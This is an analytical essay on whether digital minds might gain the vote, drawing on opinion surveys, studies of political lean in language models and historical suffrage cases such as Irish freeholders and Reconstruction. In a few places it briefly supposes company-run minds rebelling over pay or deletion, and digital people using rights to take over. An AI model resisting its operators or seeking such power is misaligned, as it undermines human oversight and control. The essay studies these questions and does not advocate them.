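Caviola and Saad carried out their survey of 67 people in February and March 2025. Eighteen participants did research on digital minds, 18 worked on AI research or policy, and seven were professional forecasters. Most of the others were philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. Caviola and Saad recruited them partly through digital minds research groups and AI safety organisations, and warn that the sample probably includes too many people who think the subject important.

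For the questions about public opinion, participants had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. They then predicted what people would think ten years later.

| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Share of citizens who will believe digital minds exist | 60% |
| Share who will want basic protection from harm for them | 50% |
| Share who will want civil rights for them as well | 30% |
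| Chance that digital minds' rights will be among the five most contentious issues in US politics | 37.5% |

About 50 people answered each of these questions, and they disagreed widely. On the last one, the middle half of the answers spanned almost 59 percentage points. They agreed more about civil rights, where only one in ten expected majority support. The question gave self-ownership as its example of a civil right and did not mention voting. Support for a digital vote might well be lower, because letting a digital mind vote takes more political power from other people than letting it own itself.

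Participants thought that close relationships with digital minds might increase support for giving them rights, while people's economic interests and wish to keep control might reduce it. Some expected companies to train digital minds not to ask for rights, which would reduce public pressure to grant them.

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2023, 38 percent of American adults supported legal rights for sentient AI and 69 percent supported banning sentient AI. These views are compatible, since someone can oppose creating a being and still think it would deserve rights once it existed. About one in five adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient.

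Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). More people supported than opposed protecting the welfare of AI systems that had experiences, but support was much weaker than for protecting animals or the environment. The median researcher gave a 25 percent chance that such systems would exist by 2034, and the median member of the public gave 30 percent.

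Legal rights, welfare protection and the vote are different things, so answers about one are a poor guide to views on another. People were also answering about beings they had never met, and their views could change quickly if a digital mind became a friend or took their job.

### How current models answer political questions

Language models are the closest thing to digital voters that researchers can test, but they are not known to be digital minds, and answering a questionnaire is different from voting. The results below come from models available by early 2025 and may not describe those in use now, because developers replace models often.

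Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, collected about 180,000 judgements from Americans on 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. Both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the leading models as leaning left. Models seemed less slanted when told to be neutral. The study measured how the answers struck readers, which is related to a model's political preferences but is not the same thing.

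Mazeika, Yin, Tamirisa and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure preferences more directly. They had models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes and inferred the preferences that best explained the models' choices. On policy questions, the models clustered on the left when compared with simulated American politicians. Larger models chose more consistently, and their preferences were more alike.

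Different companies' models resemble one another outside politics too. Jiang, Chai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. If digital voters were this alike, buying them from competing companies would not spread their votes among the parties.

A model's measured political lean depends partly on the test. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) found that models answered a popular political questionnaire differently when they could reply freely instead of picking from a list, and that small changes in wording also affected their answers. If a model changes sides when a question is reworded, it does not have a settled opinion on that question.

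Developers can also change a model's political leaning on purpose. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its political bias fell, including on questions that were not used in training. The same kind of training could presumably move a model towards a party.

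## Which cases digital voters resemble

If AI models had the vote, a company that could train them to favour a party could supply that party with voters. An emulation of a dead schoolteacher who still talks to her children would be a very different voter. No single historical case is likely to fit both, so it is easier to find precedents for three kinds of digital voter separately.

- Emulations of particular people reproduce the brain of someone who has lived in the country, with that person's memories, family and party loyalties.
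- Independent AI citizens are AI systems that run their own affairs and belong to no company. The law admits a small, fixed number of them.
- Company-run minds are near-identical copies of a few models. A handful of firms make them, own the computers they run on and pay for the electricity.

The ten historical cases suggest asking who would defend each kind of digital voter's right to vote, whether a party strong enough to remove that right would need their support, and whether they would vote as a bloc. The table gives each kind an invented size and lean towards a party with 48 percent of the human vote.

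| Digital voters | Share of all votes (*n*) | Support for the party (*d*) | Effect, *n*(*d* − *h*) | Party's final share | Nearest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulations of particular people | 10% | 63% | 1.5 points | 49.5% | American women, 1920 |
| Independent AI citizens | 0.2% | 90% | 0.08 points | 48.1% | Northern Black men, 1870, or Estonia's non-citizens |
| Company-run minds | 16.7% | 98% | 8.3 points | 56.3% | Irish freeholders, 1793 |

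### Emulations of particular people

An emulation of a retired teacher in Oregon would start with the teacher's politics. She would remember which party she had supported and why, and she would still have the same church and family. Women who gained the vote in 1920 already had party loyalties, which they had absorbed from their families. The emulation's loyalties would come from the teacher's decades of voting, so emulations like her would probably divide among the parties at first.

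Digital voters would not split between parties exactly as living voters do. Early emulations would probably be expensive, so most would come from people who were old and well off. In the table, they are therefore 15 points more likely than living voters to support a party that promises low taxes. With a tenth of all votes, they would add 1.5 points to that party's share, about as much as women added to the Republican share in 1928, but the low-tax party would still lose.

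If a tenth of the votes is ten million, the other main party would get 3.7 million of them. If it tried to disenfranchise emulations, it would risk losing those votes and anger living relatives who thought of an emulation as their mother. The teacher would also have a strong moral claim to the vote. Shulman and Bostrom recommend the principle that two beings have the same moral status if they function alike and have the same conscious experience, whatever material they run on. A government that accepted this principle would struggle to explain why her right to vote had ended when her body died.

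The comparison with women weakens over time because emulations could accumulate across generations, as women voters did not. Suppose there are always 100 million living voters, a million people a year become emulations when they die, and no emulation ever stops running. After 30 years, emulations would be 23 percent of the electorate. Electorates change their views partly because younger people replace older ones, so living voters would drift away from emulations who kept their opinions. If the gap between the two groups' support for a candidate grew to 25 points, emulations would shift the candidate's overall share of the vote by nearly 6 points.

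Inheritance and pensions could also divide emulations from their heirs, who would otherwise be their most natural defenders. A husband and wife in 1920 usually lived on the same income, but an emulated mother who kept her house would leave nothing to her children, and she might claim her pension for centuries.

Much would depend on whether the parties divided over whether emulations were conscious. *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* (2026) suggests that some people may come to see AI systems as conscious because they have formed emotional bonds with them, while others find the idea absurd. If both parties contained believers and sceptics, neither would gain much by attacking the emulations' vote. But if the sceptics gathered in one party, that party could campaign against emulations as Southern Democrats campaigned against Black voters.

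An emulation's rights might also change at a border. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes how American law treated slaves as both people and property, which caused conflicts between slave states and places that had abolished slavery, as when slaveholders demanded the return of people who had escaped to free states. Idaho already denies personhood to AI, so an emulated teacher who voted in Oregon might have no legal standing if somebody moved her software to a server in Idaho.

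### Independent AI citizens under a cap

Suppose a country admits 200,000 independent AI citizens, and they all vote in an election with 100 million votes. Even if 90 percent chose the same party, they would raise its share by only 0.08 percentage points. They could decide a very close election but usually wouldn't change the result. Northern Black men after 1870 had a larger effect, perhaps 0.8 percentage points in a typical state, and they kept the vote.

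But a party also loses little by opposing a small group. A party that gave up all its AI supporters in this example would lose 20,000 votes, and would gain overall if its stand won more than that among 100 million human voters. Estonia's parties faced a similar calculation in 2025, when nearly all of them voted to disenfranchise non-citizens whose votes most of them had never won. Northern Black men were better protected, because the Republicans also needed Black votes in the South and had put the ban on racial exclusion into the Constitution. AI citizens would need a party with a comparable reason to support them, and their 0.2 percent of the vote would be too small to be that reason.

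Even if AI citizens were a small share of voters nationally, they could be a majority, or close to one, in some places. Suppose they vote wherever their computers are, and a data centre with 10,000 of them stands in a county with 15,000 human voters. They would cast 40 percent of the votes. If 90 percent of them supported a candidate whom 45 percent of the humans supported, they would raise the candidate's share from 45 to 63 percent. The council they helped elect would decide the data centre's taxes and its access to local water. Many human residents would probably react as Sinhalese politicians did in the hill districts of Ceylon.

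A separate electoral roll would prevent this, and Ceylon put some Indian Tamils in a separate electoral district. But a separate roll would also single out the group and make its votes easier to take away. Assigning the AI citizens to districts across the country at random would avoid both problems, though their representatives would then have little reason to pay attention to them.

A court might admit AI citizens before any legislature had agreed to it. Rights granted by a distant court can last. In 1929 the Privy Council in London overturned Canada's Supreme Court and ruled that Canadian women were "persons" who could sit in the Senate, and the ruling still stands. But Canadian women had been voting in federal elections for a decade by then, so they could punish a party that tried to reverse it. AI citizens who had just won a lawsuit would have nothing like that power. And in Ceylon and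 Estonia, the courts sided with the legislature when it took votes away.

The admitting authority would also have to decide who qualified. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that a person in the political sense is someone with a sense of justice and a conception of a good life, and that an AI system could have both without feeling anything. They do not think current systems qualify. They object to a test of sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, because no candidate, human or AI, could prove it to every reasonable sceptic. Registrars could use such a test to pass or fail anyone they liked, much as they did with Southern literacy tests.

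Having no test at all would be worse. *Human Indignity* (2018) warns that an AI could gain legal personhood by controlling a company, with no minimum intelligence required, so a program of a few "if" statements might qualify. A test of political judgement that candidates can study for and appeal against seems a reasonable middle course, but the South's experience is a reason to worry about who marks it.

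A country could also grant some rights without the vote. The philosopher David Gunkel pointed out in 2020 that recognising one right for a robot, such as privacy, does not mean giving it the vote. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue, since these rights could prevent great harm. It also warns that some rights could give digital people more legitimate power, making it easier for them to take over.

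A limited vote has sometimes led to a full one, but not always. From 1913, Illinois women could vote for president but not for state legislators, and they had the full vote seven years later. Estonia's non-citizens could vote only in local elections for 32 years, and then lost that right.

### Company-run minds and the Irish freeholders

Company-run minds would resemble the Irish freeholders more than they would resemble women or Black Southerners. An Irish landlord created a voter by granting a lease and could evict the tenant, much as a firm would create a voter by starting another copy of its software and could switch that copy off.

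In the table's example, 20 million company-run minds vote alongside 100 million humans, and 98 percent of the digital minds support one party, which wins with 56.3 percent of the vote. If the firms retrained these minds before the next election so that only 2 percent supported it, the party would fall to 40.3 percent without any human voter changing sides. The firms could also do this by replacing the minds instead of retraining them. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to lead owners to delete older digital minds and replace them with the newest version, so most of these voters might be new at every election.

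The secret ballot weakened British landlords' control over their tenants' votes, but it would not protect digital minds run by a company. A firm that could inspect a mind's memory could look up how it voted, or run a copy before the vote and ask for its choice. Protecting these minds would mean restricting what their owners could see and change, which is a much larger intrusion into a business than the secret ballot was.

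As long as firms controlled the votes of the digital minds they run, they would have every reason to defend those votes. In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) argue that the closest legal parallel to robot rights is corporate rights, which in their view have mainly helped the owners of capital gain outsized political influence at the expense of workers, consumers and voters. This is a strong argument against giving the vote to company-run minds, and the firms' rivals and the losing party would presumably be right to make it too.

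The freeholders lost the vote because they revolted, which suggests a second stage. Company-run minds might rebel over pay, deletion or ownership of their work. Firms that had paid lobbyists to protect the minds' vote would then want to end it, and would find allies in every party that had lost elections because of it. The minds would lose their defenders at about the time they began voting in their own interest.

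But a revolt is less likely than it was in Ireland. The freeholders had a religion their landlords did not share, and parish priests and a national association organised them. Digital minds run by a company might have no source of loyalty outside the firm that trained them.

If digital minds began voting against the firms that run them, the Black Southerners of 1868 would be a closer guide than the freeholders. The firms would control both the work and the homes of these minds, as planters controlled those of sharecroppers. Stopping the minds from voting would be much easier than stopping Black Southerners was in the 1870s, because a firm could pause its servers for a day. Democrats needed armed companies in every county, and they had to frighten people again before each election.

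Lawmakers could avoid most of this by having copies share a vote, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest. If the 20 million minds were copies of four models, they'd have four votes between them and *n* would be almost zero, so no party would need to disenfranchise them.

### Shared lives or separate interests

The best argument that digital voters would resemble newly enfranchised women is that many digital minds might live and work among humans. A digital farm manager in Iowa would benefit from high crop prices and a digital nurse in Boston from hospital funding, so they would take opposite sides in many of the disputes that already divide Iowa from Boston. People who employed or loved a digital mind might also vote to protect its rights.

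Parties would have reason to compete for digital voters who switched between parties, and a party that had won many of them would not want to lose them. Politicians who oppose a group's admission to the vote often seek its support afterwards, as the National Party did with Coloured South Africans.

But a digital voter that shares a home with a human may also be under that person's control. Suppose a fifth of human voters own a digital companion that votes exactly as they do, and 60 percent of these owners support a party that 45 percent of other human voters support. The party has 48 percent of the human vote, and the companions raise its share to 50 percent of all votes. The companions divide between the parties, as women did, but only because each one gives its owner a second vote, and someone who could afford ten companions would have eleven votes.

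The argument for the Reconstruction precedent starts from material interests. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a basic income, a regular payment to everyone, which governments might introduce if AI took most people's jobs. In a hypothetical example, a government that pays $10,000 a year to each of 100 million people spends $1 trillion. If 900 million digital minds also had an equal claim, the same budget would pay everyone $1,000. A digital mind might live on that, but a person in most rich countries could not. Digital minds could also argue that their need was greater, since a given sum would support more of them.

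A dispute over electricity might divide digital and human voters. The nearest parallel is the conflict over wages, land and taxes in the South after 1867, where nearly all of one group had interests that most of the other group opposed. Women and men had no such dispute in 1920. Higher electricity prices would hurt humans with low incomes most, so a digital bloc could find itself opposed to the poorest existing voters, whereas the freed people's economic opponents were mostly landowners.

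A party could also gain simply by opposing digital suffrage. If only about three in ten citizens wanted civil rights for digital minds, as Caviola and Saad's experts expected, a party that opposed those rights would start with a large advantage among human voters. Its opposition would hurt it at the polls only if digital voters already cast a substantial share of the votes, and by then many humans might think it too late to act. The most dangerous period would probably be the first few elections, when there were enough digital voters to frighten people but too few to punish a party for attacking them.

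The argument from interests seems stronger for digital minds that did not begin as human beings. Work ties did not protect sharecroppers, and household ties protected women when they also shared the household's money. A digital nurse would share her colleagues' interest in the hospital but not in food prices or housing. For emulations, the precedent of women's suffrage is more convincing, at least until their interests in pensions and inheritance diverge from those of the living.

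### How digital voters differ from every earlier group

Women, working men and freed people already lived in the country when they gained the vote. Most had been born there, and their work supported the people deciding whether to admit them. Ceylon's politicians called estate workers foreign. Independent AI citizens and company-run minds would be new arrivals, so their opponents could make that charge more plausibly.

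Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask whether people should create artificial persons at all. Opponents of digital suffrage might also leave voting law unchanged and ban the creation of new digital minds, an option that opponents of women's suffrage never had. Irish landlords did something similar after 1829, when they kept the electorate small by no longer granting the leases that carried the vote.

The size of earlier groups was roughly fixed in the short run, with the Irish leases the only real exception among the historical cases. In 1866 a member of Parliament could estimate how many working men a £7 rent threshold would admit, and both parties could work out whether they would gain. Copying would make the number of digital voters impossible to forecast, and they might be impossible to count even afterwards. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that "one person, one vote" assumes people whom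 officials can count, whereas an AI system might split into identical duplicates and merge them again. Existing voters could not judge a proposal by looking at the newcomers, so they would have to trust a rule about copying and somebody's power to enforce it.

Unlike earlier groups that gained the vote, digital voters might have preferences designed by a developer. Shulman and Bostrom defend designing preferences by arguing that a machine intelligence has no obvious default character, so its makers must choose some preferences for it and may as well choose good ones. That is a fair defence of choosing, but it doesn't settle who should choose. A party that wanted digital votes might find it cheaper to lobby the firm that trains the voters than to persuade the voters themselves.

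Earlier groups that gained the vote also needed the existing voters. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that justice makes sense among beings who have roughly equal power, are vulnerable to one another and compete for limited resources. Digital minds that could copy themselves, restore themselves from backups and live on electricity might not depend on humans in the same way. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar conclude that simply extending human political rights to artificial persons would be a mistake. They ask whether humans and artificial persons should share a constitution or deal with each other more as separate peoples do.

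### Does the comparison demean people?

Some critics reject any comparison between machines and groups who once lacked rights. Gunkel has argued that people defined slaves, women and "other races" as less than human, and that the same habit of exclusion lies behind the refusal to consider rights for robots. Birhane and van Dijk (2020), in *Robot Rights?*, answer that putting these people in a list with robots "dehumanizes the actual humans in the list". They say slavery was wrong because it treated people as instruments. In their view a robot is an instrument, so comparing it to a slave presents the kind of thing slaves were reduced to as a fellow victim.

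They also object to phrases such as "we emancipated women", which suggest that enlightened men handed out freedom and might now hand out more. This criticism applies to much writing about enfranchisement, which can overlook how much freed people and suffragists did to win the vote for themselves.

One reply is that the comparison here concerns how existing voters behave. The historical cases help to predict the conduct of landlords, legislators and party leaders, who would be human in the digital case too. Comparing their motives in 1829 with their possible motives in 2050 implies nothing about the worth of the tenants. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar take a similar position. They cite past exclusions as a reason to prefer criteria that outsiders can show they meet, but say they are not drawing "an easy analogy" and that the case for artificial persons is far less obvious.

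The reply does not fully resolve the difficulty. Comparing near-identical software to a Black electorate that voted almost unanimously could suggest that Black voters were interchangeable. They were united because slavery and the Black Codes had given them the same urgent reason to oppose the Democrats, and many of them risked their lives to vote together. Copies that agreed because a firm had trained them alike would resemble those voters only in how uniformly they voted.

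Companies could also use the comparison to serve their own interests. Birhane and colleagues call the idea of robot rights a smoke screen that could protect companies from responsibility for the harm their products do. A firm that wanted votes for its servers might well invoke the voting rights marches at Selma, but it would more closely resemble the Irish landlord who multiplied leases before an election.

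Birhane and van Dijk's deeper claim is that machines are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights. If so, there will never be a digital mind, and the question of its vote will never arise. Others who reject rights for today's machines leave more room. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who had argued that robots should be slaves, agreed in *clones should not be slaves* (2015) that nobody should own a being that matters morally. Gunkel said in Sentience Institute's *David Gunkel on robot rights* (2022) that even the comparison with animals has a limit, because current machines have no interests. The objection to the comparison is therefore strongest for the systems that exist now and weakest for a faithful emulation of a person.

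### Using precedents that fit only in part

A precedent is a useful guide only if digital voters share the feature that produced its outcome. Women were about half of every class, region and church, and emulations might be spread almost as evenly if scanning became cheap. Company-run minds would not be, so the calm that followed women's suffrage in the United States in 1920 is very weak evidence about them.

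Reconstruction ended as it did partly because white Southerners could frighten voters with guns, and partly because Congress and the army stopped protecting those voters. Guns would be less of a threat to digital minds with backups, but losing protection would matter at least as much, because digital minds would always depend on someone else for their computers. A federal law that protected their right to vote but not their electricity supply would do little for them, just as the Fifteenth Amendment did little for Black voters in Mississippi in 1890.

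The Irish precedent applies most directly to digital voters because it depended on an owner who could create voters and a parliament in which those voters had little weight. Its main lesson is that lawmakers should separate the power to create voters from the power to direct them before anyone has both.

South Africa's settlement may be the one humans would most want to copy, but it would also be the hardest. White South Africans negotiated protections for their property, pensions and place in government while they still controlled the army. The ANC had reason to keep the bargain afterwards because it needed their skills, their taxes and a working economy. Humans facing a digital majority could also negotiate before the first election, but earlier extensions of the vote give no evidence on whether that majority would still need anything from them twenty years later.
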